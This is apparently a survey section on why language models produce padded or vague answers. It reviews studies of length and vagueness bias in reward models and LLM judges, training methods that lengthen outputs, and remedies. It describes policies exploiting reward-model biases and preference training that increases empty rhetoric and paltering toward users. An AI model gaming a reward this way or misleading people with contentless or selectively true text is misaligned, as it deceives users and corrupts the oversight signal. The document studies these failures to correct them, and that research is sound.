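Surprisal doesn't measure whether a fact is relevant. Suppose that 40 per cent of museums close on Mondays and 1 per cent are in buildings from 1911. "It is closed on Mondays" then has a weight of 0.9, and "The building dates from 1911" has a weight of 4.6. CORE would select both and count them equally. If the weights were used to measure value, the building's age would score five times as high as the answer to the user's question. Jiang and colleagues address this with an optional step, in which a language model judges whether the original sentence is relevant and CORE drops its subclaims if it isn't. Wanner and colleagues use finer labels, but these also depend on a language model's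 opinion of what the user needs.

The list of obvious statements also depends on the reader. For biographies, it includes "is famous" and "is a star". This makes sense for a collection of actors and footballers, but it would give little weight to the surprising claim that an apparently ordinary person is famous. Jiang and colleagues let users write their own lists, so a medical publisher could add facts that every pharmacist knows when the readers are pharmacists and leave them out when the readers are teenagers.

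A developer could also add the user's own message to the list. CORE would then drop sentences that restate the message, but it would give just as little weight to the answer "No, it is closed on Mondays", which also follows from the message. A language model would probably label that answer as vital to the question, but CORE would keep it only if the label overrode the low weight. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Wanner and colleagues tested such a rule.

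## Whether reward models and judges prefer empty text

Reward models and LLM judges often score longer answers higher, and longer answers often contain more information. The preference is a fault only when the extra text adds nothing useful. To find out what affects the scores, researchers write two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one respect, such as repetition or vagueness, and see which scores higher.

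### The same list twice

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran an early test of whether LLM judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information. They then put the reworded list before the original, so an answer with five points now had ten items but no new information. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer.

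Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3 per cent), and GPT-4 failed on two. All three declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could recognise equal content when the wording also matched. The sample is small, and GPT-4 judged rewordings it had written itself.

GPT-4 also noticed repetition in an ordinary comparison. Two models had explained how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, with three examples each. One model wrote "increasing the money supply" in all three. The other described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 criticised the first answer as repetitive and praised the second as accurate, missing an error in the second answer's first example. That example claims that bond purchases may push interest rates up, when they normally push them down.

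Later judges differ considerably. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length and treated a tie as the right verdict. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
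| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, −0.12 means that Claude chose the shorter answer only six times more often than the longer one, which could be chance. The three positive scores are harder to dismiss. All five judges also preferred a complete answer to a cut-off copy of it in at least 88 per cent of 25 further pairs, so none of them simply favoured short text. (One summary in the paper gives all five judges a preference for shorter answers, which contradicts these detailed results.)

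### Longer answers that contain more

A judge that prefers long answers may have good reason to, if they are more informative. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two effects. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x)$$

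$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and is by definition independent of length. $H$ is "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, using a formula from John von Neumann's book on quantum mechanics.

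GPT-4 answered the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models by win rate. GPT-4 then produced altered answers and judged them against the ordinary ones. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no preference.

As a judge, GPT-4 evidently did not always favour longer answers. Pasting an answer three times tripled its length without changing its information mass, and its win rate fell below 50 per cent. Another prompt asked for long answers full of broad, unrelated details, and these lost by a wide margin even though their entropy was similar to that of the ordinary answers.

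Other prompts asked for either a brief answer with only the crucial points or a detailed one covering everything relevant. Twenty-five people who worked in technology also judged these answers. Hu and colleagues then repeated the comparison using reference answers of similar length, matched within 200-word ranges.

| Altered answer | Compared with | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
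| Concise | The ordinary answer | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Detailed | The ordinary answer | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Concise | An answer of similar length | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | An answer of similar length | 56.0% | 55.4% |

People favored the concise answers even less than GPT-4 did. Matching the answers' lengths cut the detailed answers' lead by about half among people and two thirds with GPT-4. People therefore mostly shared GPT-4's preference for detail.

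Hu and colleagues also found that ten reward models gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed ones the highest. They interpret this as length bias. But people ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order, so the ranking alone can't show that the reward models were wrong.

Length helped only up to a point. GPT-4 wrote answers in five bands of length, and their win rates against the ordinary answers rose from 20.7 per cent at an average of 146 words to 71.2 per cent at 708. At 913 words the win rate fell to 67.0 per cent, although entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent and therefore less desirable. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a rise in win rate can be attributed to information and a fall to lost desirability. Their measure of information also scored the unrelated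 details about as high as the ordinary answers, although those details were no use to the reader. Other uses of entropy have the same weakness.

In one example, GPT-4 and people each judged answers to a question about whether a tweet that called a woman an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose one of about 200. Even the shorter answer began with the remark that such judgements can be subjective and often depend on various factors.

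### Vague answers of the same length

That remark would be vague at any length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested vagueness separately from length. They also tested jargon, flattery and the use of lists.

For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to strengthen one of these features, and then rewrote the result to weaken that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any general effect of rewriting would be present in both.

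To change the length, the researchers told GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter and alter nothing else. To make an answer vague, they asked for an overview that sounded comprehensive and touched on many aspects without enough detail about any. The specific version had to cover the most relevant aspect in depth and be about as long as the vague one. In one pair, about research on generating clarifying questions, the specific answer mentions two families of language models and describes training on ambiguous dialogues. The vague one has headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", with broad remarks under each. The reward model preferred the vague answer, but most of the human judges preferred the specific one.

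For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs, and the majority counted as the human choice. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the reward model's score for the version with more of the feature, minus its score for the other version. Let $h_i$ be 1 if people chose the version with more of the feature and 0 if they didn't. The two metrics are

$$\mathrm{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \mathrm{miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\big|$$

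where $\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i>0]$ is 1 if the difference is positive and 0 otherwise. Skew is how often the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. Equal skews can hide complete disagreement. If a reward model picks the vague version in the first five of ten pairs and people pick it in the last five, both have a skew of 50 per cent, but they disagree on all ten pairs.

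The skew towards longer versions averaged 60.1 per cent across four reward models, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. The skew towards vague versions was about 61 per cent, and the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs, whereas random choices would disagree on about half. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. The vague and specific answers were about equally long, so a preference for length can't explain the vagueness result, which is the most direct evidence so far that scorers can favour empty text even when it isn't longer.

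Format could account for part of it, however. An overview of many aspects lends itself to headings and lists, as in the example about clarifying questions. The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5 per cent of the pairs that tested lists, and people preferred structure almost as much. Soumik found that four of his five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On 30 of those pairs, two people chose the formatted version only 57 per cent of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. A judge that favours headings might prefer a vague answer because it looks organised.

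The human votes also call for caution, because the researchers voted on the vagueness pairs themselves, although they had designed the test. They did so because the questions were technical. They agreed fairly well, with a reported rate of 85.7 per cent. That rate counts a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so all three agreed on about 57 per cent of the pairs that had a majority. The paid participants who compared long and short versions had a rate of 71.9 per cent, so by the same calculation they were unanimous on only about 16 per cent. The 33.7 per cent figure therefore comes from mostly close votes.

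The longer versions were not always empty, either. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise grows into a long one that also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. Still, the instruction in this experiment was to change only the length, whereas Hu's detailed answers were supposed to cover more. That difference probably explains why people disliked the longer answers here but liked the detailed ones in Hu's experiment. Reward models preferred the longer text in both.

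### Where the preference comes from

Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated how strongly each of five features correlated with an answer being chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so reward models tended to prefer answers with these features, while people slightly disfavored them. These averages don't show how strong the effect was for vagueness alone.

All four reward models learned from the same preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that reward models turn these modest imbalances into much stronger preferences. Detecting a list is easier than judging whether an explanation is right, so favouring lists is an easy way for a model to improve its predictions.

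Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest a different explanation for vagueness. Raters can penalize a specific claim when it turns out to be false, but a vague one gives them little to object to. If a museum closes at five, a rater who knows this would mark down "It is open until six" but not "Opening hours can depend on many factors." Over many comparisons, a reward model could learn that general statements are rarely penalized. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

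The researchers tested a repair using what they call counterfactual pairs. They selected existing training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. For vagueness, this trained the reward model to prefer the good answer to a vague version of the bad one. They used 1,000 counterfactual pairs for vagueness and another 1,000 for length.

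Average disagreement with people across the five features fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon:

| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
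| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The repaired models chose the longer version about 15 points less often, but their agreement with people did not clearly improve. A reward model can choose long answers at the right overall rate and still reject the wrong ones. The close votes on length would also make an improvement hard to detect.

The gain for vagueness is clearer, but its cause is less certain. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, from the same kind of instruction. The repaired models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's overview style, with its many headings and broad categories, and might still accept a single vague sentence in an otherwise plain answer. The new pairs also never compared vague and specific versions of the same answer, because GPT-4o only made vague the answers that had already been rejected.

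### Reward models that penalize long solutions

Some reward models now have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words by explaining each step more fully and adding context.

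The reward models had to score the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length made no difference, they would succeed equally often with the short and the long version.

| Reward model | Short correct solution beats the incorrect one | Long correct solution beats the incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
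| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model was no better than chance when the solutions were about equally long. Its 83.7 per cent came from choosing the longer text, which was always correct in that column. The four newer models were much better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but did worse when the correct solution was expanded. AllenAI's model lost 25 points. The incorrect solution was the same in both columns, so on at least a quarter of the problems the model scored the short correct solution above the incorrect one and the expanded version below it.

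Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. A pupil might need the added explanation, so their experiment doesn't show that the newer models recognise padding. The Llama model could also have introduced mistakes when it expanded the solutions, and the researchers describe checking correctness only before that step.

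The newer models don't penalize length everywhere. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, longer answers still tended to get higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 for these four models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. But those figures pool answers to different questions, and the correlation may arise because some questions call for long answers and get good ones. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10. This second comparison is more relevant to a developer choosing between several answers to one question.

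To correct the bias without retraining, Fein and colleagues worked on the reward model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the score. They averaged the hidden states for long correct solutions and for short ones, took the difference between the averages as the direction for length, and scaled it to length one. With $h$ for the hidden state and $p$ for that direction, the corrected state is

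$$h_{\mathrm{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The correction removes only the component of $h$ along $p$. AllenAI's success rate with long solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, while its rate with short ones stayed near 81. DeBERTa's rate with long solutions fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, about what one would expect from a model that can't judge the mathematics. The correction can therefore raise or lower the success rate with long solutions, but it addresses the difference between long and short text, so a short, vague answer would score much as before.

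### Open doubt and safe generalities

The same reward models also tended to penalise expressions of doubt, which can be informative. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions from four collections. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced how often the models preferred them to incorrect ones by 22.6 percentage points on average. When the phrase was added to incorrect answers, where doubt was justified, most of the models still usually preferred the confident version. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the doubtful wrong answer to the confident one only 0.7 per cent of the time.

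This contrasts with the results on vagueness. A reward model with both tendencies would penalize an honest "I'm not sure whether the museum opens on Easter Monday" and might reward "Opening hours on public holidays can depend on many factors", which expresses no doubt but doesn't answer the question either. No experiment has compared the two directly. Fein's phrase also appeared before every answer, whether or not the doubt was well founded, so a reward model might reasonably have learned that such phrases often go with poor answers. A policy trained on these scores would still have little incentive to state its doubts plainly.

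### Which kinds of emptiness scorers miss

Good judge models detect repetition. GPT-4 rejected answers that were pasted three times and usually caught lists that repeated the same points in different words. Weaker judges missed the reworded repetition, so a developer can't assume that a judge will detect it.

GPT-4 also penalized irrelevant details, but Hu's prompt had asked for text full of unrelated material, and few real answers are so obviously off topic. For example, an answer to someone planning a museum visit might mention the year the museum was built, which is on topic but doesn't help with the visit. Judges have also sometimes given credit to answers with no content at all.

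The clearest weakness of reward models and judges is that they can mistake vague text for a thorough answer. Such text can cover many topics in confident wording under tidy headings without saying anything false. To detect that it is empty, a scorer has to check whether it rules out any of the options the user is choosing between. A length penalty doesn't check for this, so a reward model that marks down long text could still reward "It depends".

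None of these experiments separately tests other common forms of padding, such as restatements of the user's message, statements of common knowledge, or conclusions that any reader would draw at once. A test could start from "No, it is closed on Mondays" and add either "It is open from Tuesday to Sunday", which the user had already written, or "It is also closed this Tuesday", which the user needs to know. The additions are almost equally long, so a scorer that detects padding should score the second higher, while one that only penalises length would score them about the same.

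## How training and uncertainty lengthen answers

A scorer's bias affects the answers people read only when developers train a policy on its scores. Experiments that change one part of this training show that the reward model and the formula for updating the policy can both lengthen answers, and that preference training can make answers emptier. Models also write more when they are uncertain, but most of the evidence for that is correlational.

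### Reward gains that came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a model's reward gain came from writing longer answers. They trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers, Stack contains votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a model was told to write both the good and the bad replies. Training made answers longer on all three datasets.

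To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bands, so nearly all the gain came from a shift to longer answers. Few WebGPT answers from before and after training were equally long, so this estimate is shaky. But in a second run with a stronger KL penalty, still only 15 per cent of the gain came from anything other than length.

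They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens, $n$, and a target length, $L$:

$$R=1-\left|\frac{n}{L}-1\right|$$

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, regardless of content. A panel of LLM judges compared each trained policy with the same model before PPO.

| Data | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length formula |
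|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On this test the learned reward models were hardly better than a formula that ignored the words. Even if the judges favoured length, that can't explain all of the wins. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of its comparisons. When the researchers instead took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive filler would differ from the original model's text and incur a large penalty, so the policy may have added description to reach the target length with a smaller one. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53 per cent.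 Rewarding length can therefore add some useful detail as well as padding.

The preference for length started from small imbalances in the data. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would have matched the human choice in 55.7 per cent of pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. During training, the reward models gave most pairs nearly equal scores, and when they strongly favoured one answer, rightly or wrongly, it was usually the longer one. Wang and colleagues suggest that policies then exploit features like length because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

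To test whether the reward model was the cause, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the data until length gave answers no advantage. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and beat the standard one in 57 per cent of comparisons. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6 per cent of the time, barely above chance. On RLCD, the reward model still favoured length, and answers grew from 59 to 82 tokens. The reward model can therefore cause answers to lengthen, but balancing its data doesn't always prevent this.

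Newer reward models depend less on length. For answers to the same prompt, Singhal and colleagues found average correlations between length and score of 0.55 to 0.72 on the three datasets, whereas Fein and colleagues reported only 0.10 in 2026. A policy trained with the newer models should get less reward for writing longer answers, although these correlations don't show what a trained policy writes. It could still be rewarded for vagueness, because the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague answers even at equal length.

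### Dividing the penalty by the answer's length

GRPO can lengthen answers even when the reward is a simple check of correctness. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace this to the factor $1/n_i$, the division by the number of tokens. Suppose that two answers to a mathematics question are wrong, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, and that both have an advantage of −1. The weights on each token are then

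$$\frac{-1}{100}=-0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{-1}{1000}=-0.001$$

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the standard calculation multiplies that sum by the advantage. Every token in a wrong answer should therefore get −1, however many there are. Dividing by length makes each answer's weights add up to −1 instead, so the update treats the long wrong answer as if it were a tenth as bad as the short one. Training suppresses short wrong answers faster, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, whose tokens get +0.01 each, compared with +0.001 for long ones.

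Because the division doesn't depend on content, 900 tokens of repetition dilute the penalty as much as 900 tokens of genuine but mistaken reasoning.

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, and compared it with the original by training a small Qwen model on mathematics questions. With both versions, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With the original, they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and made wrong answers on five benchmarks substantially shorter, without reducing accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that the correction did not change performance trends.

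Because only the formula differed, this is good evidence that the formula contributed to the extra length. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. That second division gives extra weight to questions that nearly every answer gets right or nearly every answer gets wrong.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. One of these is Hugging Face's TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used. If the 2023 version of TRL had the same flaw, it may have contributed to the longer answers they observed. But it can't explain their result with the balanced Stack data, where changing the reward model's data was enough to make answers shorter.

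Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and question answering. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies on the quality of model-written code. It cites a finding that code from AI agents was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source projects. Kadam considers both reward models and GRPO plausible causes, but notes that neither one's effect on code quality was studied directly.

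### When the reward ignores length

Correcting the formula removes an incentive to write long wrong answers, but it doesn't reward the policy for stopping sooner. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* that a reward for correctness alone makes excess reasoning inevitable, because no finite average stopping point is optimal. This holds only if further reasoning never lowers the chance of a correct answer on balance, since otherwise stopping earlier would earn more reward.

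Researchers measured the excess reasoning in 1,880 correct solutions by four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They cut each chain of reasoning after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer at once. Depending on the model and the test, 61 to 93 per cent of the steps came after the point at which the model could first answer correctly. When GPT-4o-mini had to answer from the same partial reasoning, the figure was 31 to 60 per cent.

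These percentages probably overstate the waste. A model that can answer after one step may not have needed that step either, which would mean the question was easy, not that the reasoning was empty. A check that finds no mistake also counts as redundant, although nobody could know the result beforehand. And the text is reasoning before the answer, which many assistants hide from users, so its length affects cost and waiting time more than reading time.

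### Why DPO can lengthen answers

DPO's loss compares the log-probabilities of whole answers, which are sums over tokens. If training makes every token 1 per cent more probable, an answer of 30 tokens becomes 1.35 times as probable, while one of 300 tokens becomes about 20 times as probable. The same small change per token therefore separates a preferred answer from a rejected one far more when the preferred answer is long.

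*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes DPO's verbosity to its sensitivity to length, which leads training to raise the probability of longer preferred answers and neglect shorter ones. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also found that DPO exploits length. They link this to answers unlike those in the training pairs, for which the data provide no direct guidance. The explanations are compatible, since a policy could learn from the training pairs to favor longer answers, then produce answers longer than any in those pairs.

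### Wordy answers and uncertainty

People often hesitate and talk around a question when they don't know the answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) looked for similar behavior in language models. They call it verbosity compensation and define it as giving a response that could be shortened without losing meaning, even though the prompt asked for a concise one.

The researchers tested 14 models on five sets of questions about research papers, books, encyclopedia articles and exam subjects. Every reference answer had at most three words, and the prompt asked for a single phrase if possible. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. This threshold is strict, but they checked samples by hand and judged the longer responses wordy.

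All the models gave verbose responses on all five sets. Llama 3 70B did so least, at 13.6 per cent on average. GPT-4o averaged 29.4 per cent, with a range from 15 per cent on exam questions to 50.4 per cent on questions about books and films. (The paper's summary gives only the last of these figures, as GPT-4's frequency.)

Many of the verbose responses that were at least partly wrong were uninformative in familiar ways. For a question about the size of a dataset that had 3,029 items, one model output "It is very large." For a question about what costumes some teenagers had to wear, another listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Other responses repeated words from the question or added details.

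Verbose responses were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy as recall, the share of the reference answer's words that a response contains, so extra words could not lower the score.

| Questions | Recall of concise responses | Recall of verbose responses |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (Qasper) | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| Several long documents (LongBench) | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| Books and films (NarrativeQA) | 39.0% | 29.7% |
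| A fact buried among 30 documents (NQ30) | 54.6% | 45.3% |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 65.8% | 53.1% |

These are averages over the 14 models, and some individual results go the other way. On the book and film questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash's recall was nine points higher in its verbose responses than in its concise ones.

The models also tended to be less certain when they wrote more. Zhang and colleagues measured this uncertainty in three open models with perplexity, which rises with the average surprisal of a response's tokens. Perplexity increased with length, most sharply at around three tokens. In one example they examined closely, an uncertain model spread its probability over many possible first words, and none of the informative ones stood out. The model then began with a safe word that could not end a sentence, so it had to continue.

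### Do the extra words cause the errors?

Each response was either concise or verbose, so the table compares different questions. Hard questions could produce both wordiness and mistakes without either causing the other. Zhang and colleagues didn't change a model's uncertainty to see whether its responses got longer, so their results don't establish that uncertainty causes padding.

Another of their experiments roughly tests how much verbosity depends on the question. Whenever a weaker model gave a verbose response, they passed the question to a stronger one. Gemini 1.5 Pro was verbose on 18 per cent of all questions, but on about 32 per cent of those that Gemma 2 9B had answered verbosely. The figures were 26 and 33 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet following Llama 3 8B, and 29 and 30 per cent for GPT-4o following Mistral 7B. Some questions do seem to make several models verbose, but shared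 difficulty explains only part of the verbosity.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, come closer to showing that unnecessary text can cause errors. They replaced the final question in school mathematics problems with one whose answer was a number already stated in the problem. In one example, John writes a book every two months and has been writing for 20 years, and the question is how many years he has been writing. Llama 2 13B calculated how many books he had written and how much he had earned, then concluded that he had been writing for ten years.

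The researchers counted an answer as redundant if it contained a calculation. They then told the models they could skip step-by-step reasoning if the question was simple enough.

| Model | Accuracy without calculation | Accuracy with calculation | Redundant answers, before and after the instruction | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.6% | 60.7% | 47.1% → 25.7% | 79.7% → 83.6% |
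| Claude 2 | 98.8% | 84.8% | 74.7% → 40.7% | 88.4% → 88.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 87.7% | 46.3% | 80.3% → 54.4% | 54.5% → 73.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.0% | 33.8% | 88.3% → 45.8% | 39.9% → 65.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.2% | 36.3% | 88.6% → 32.7% | 41.4% → 68.3% |

The last column is the strongest evidence here, because the questions stayed the same and only the instruction changed. The instruction may also have helped in another way, by hinting that the question was easy. (About 15 per cent of the questions were faulty, by the researchers' own estimate, but both conditions used the same ones.)

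Google's PaLM, another model in the study, often gave the number first and calculated afterwards, so a mistake in the calculation couldn't affect the answer. Its accuracy was about 41 per cent with or without calculation. This suggests that unnecessary text does most harm when it comes before the answer and the answer depends on it. A closing line such as "I hope that helps!" wastes the reader's time but can't make the answer wrong.

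Chiang and Lee suspect that reward models encouraged the needless calculation. They couldn't examine the reward models behind these assistants, so they used GPT-4 and ChatGPT as stand-ins. GPT-4 chose a long wrong answer over a short correct one in 34 per cent of cases.

### Persuasion without content

Preference training can also favour text that sounds convincing but contains little. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", speech that aims to influence people without regard for the truth. One of its categories is empty rhetoric, fluent and superficially persuasive text with no useful facts or advice, such as "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone." A separate category, weasel words, covers vague qualifications such as "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some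 cases."

OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the responses according to written criteria. In two studies with a total of 1,500 people, human raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority's label 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and every time when at least 80 per cent of the raters agreed, but many cases fell short of that level of agreement.

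Liang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after preference training that aimed to satisfy users immediately. These are the reported increases in the two categories, apparently in percentage points:

| Test | Empty rhetoric | Weasel words |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping advice | +39.8 | +26.8 |
| Requests to 100 kinds of AI assistant | +9.4 | +9.9 |
| Political questions | +6.1 | +9.8 |

The comparison is between the same models before and after training, so it is evidence that this training caused the increase. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from longer responses, which have more room for a passage that fits the label. The effect was largest in shopping, where an upbeat answer can easily please a customer. After training, more than 80 per cent of the responses got the top satisfaction rating, 48 percentage points more than before.

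Some prompts also increased empty rhetoric. Telling models to reason step by step before replying did so consistently, by about 21 points for GPT-4o-mini. Telling that model to serve a company's interests as well as the user's raised it by 16 points.

Empty rhetoric had no clear effect on how well people chose products in the shopping test. Paltering, or using true statements to mislead, led to worse choices, and the harm nearly doubled after training. An assistant that praises a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks gives the customer real information, but it can do more damage than one that uses empty rhetoric, such as calling a car charming.

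## Penalising length

A linear length penalty charges the policy for every token it writes. Instead of the reward model's score alone, the policy maximises

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha\,n(y)$$

where $r$ is the score, $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\alpha$ is the price of a token. A sentence is worth keeping only if it adds more to the score than its tokens cost.

Suppose the reply to the museum question contains the answer and the two sentences below, with invented scores.

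| Sentence | Tokens | Adds to the score | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | 3 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| "The museum is also closed this Tuesday, because of a public holiday, so the next day you can visit is Wednesday." | 24 | 0.20 | 0.008 |

The reward model correctly gives the sentence about Tuesday more credit than the praise. But with $\alpha=0.01$ that sentence costs 0.24 and adds only 0.20, so the policy does better without it. The praise costs 0.03 and adds 0.05, so it stays. No other price solves the problem, because below 0.008 both sentences stay and above 0.017 both go. A linear penalty removes padding first only if padding earns less per token than useful text does, and stock phrases are short. (Expressions of doubt cost tokens too, so a penalty may also make a policy sound more certain than it should.)

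A fixed penalty per token works best when every question needs about the same amount of text. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that a linear penalty cut a model's average output from 115 tokens to 17 on a task with only two possible answers. Accuracy rose from 88.7 to 91.9 per cent, so the model evidently didn't need most of the reasoning it had been writing. The researchers expect the penalty to be harder to balance for long-form writing.

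### Separating length from quality in the reward model

Developers can also try to remove the preference for length from the reward model itself. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The sum of the two had to predict which answer people preferred. Training also minimised

$$|\rho(r_Q,n)|-\rho(r_L,n)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. A further term encourages the two scores to rely on different features of the text. The researchers then discarded the length score and trained the policy on the quality score alone.

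The quality score's correlation with length fell to −0.03, and its overall accuracy hardly changed:

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| People preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN still got most pairs wrong when people preferred the shorter answer. People preferred the longer answer in 66 per cent of the pairs, and the figures in the table imply that ODIN scored it higher in about 73 per cent and the ordinary model in about 78 per cent. The near-zero correlation does not show this bias towards longer answers, probably because it pools answers to different questions.

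Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that eight students preferred answers from policies trained with ODIN to answers from policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a linear penalty. The researchers compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, and the preference held at all three lengths tested. This suggests that the answers differed in content or wording, although nobody marked which passages were empty.

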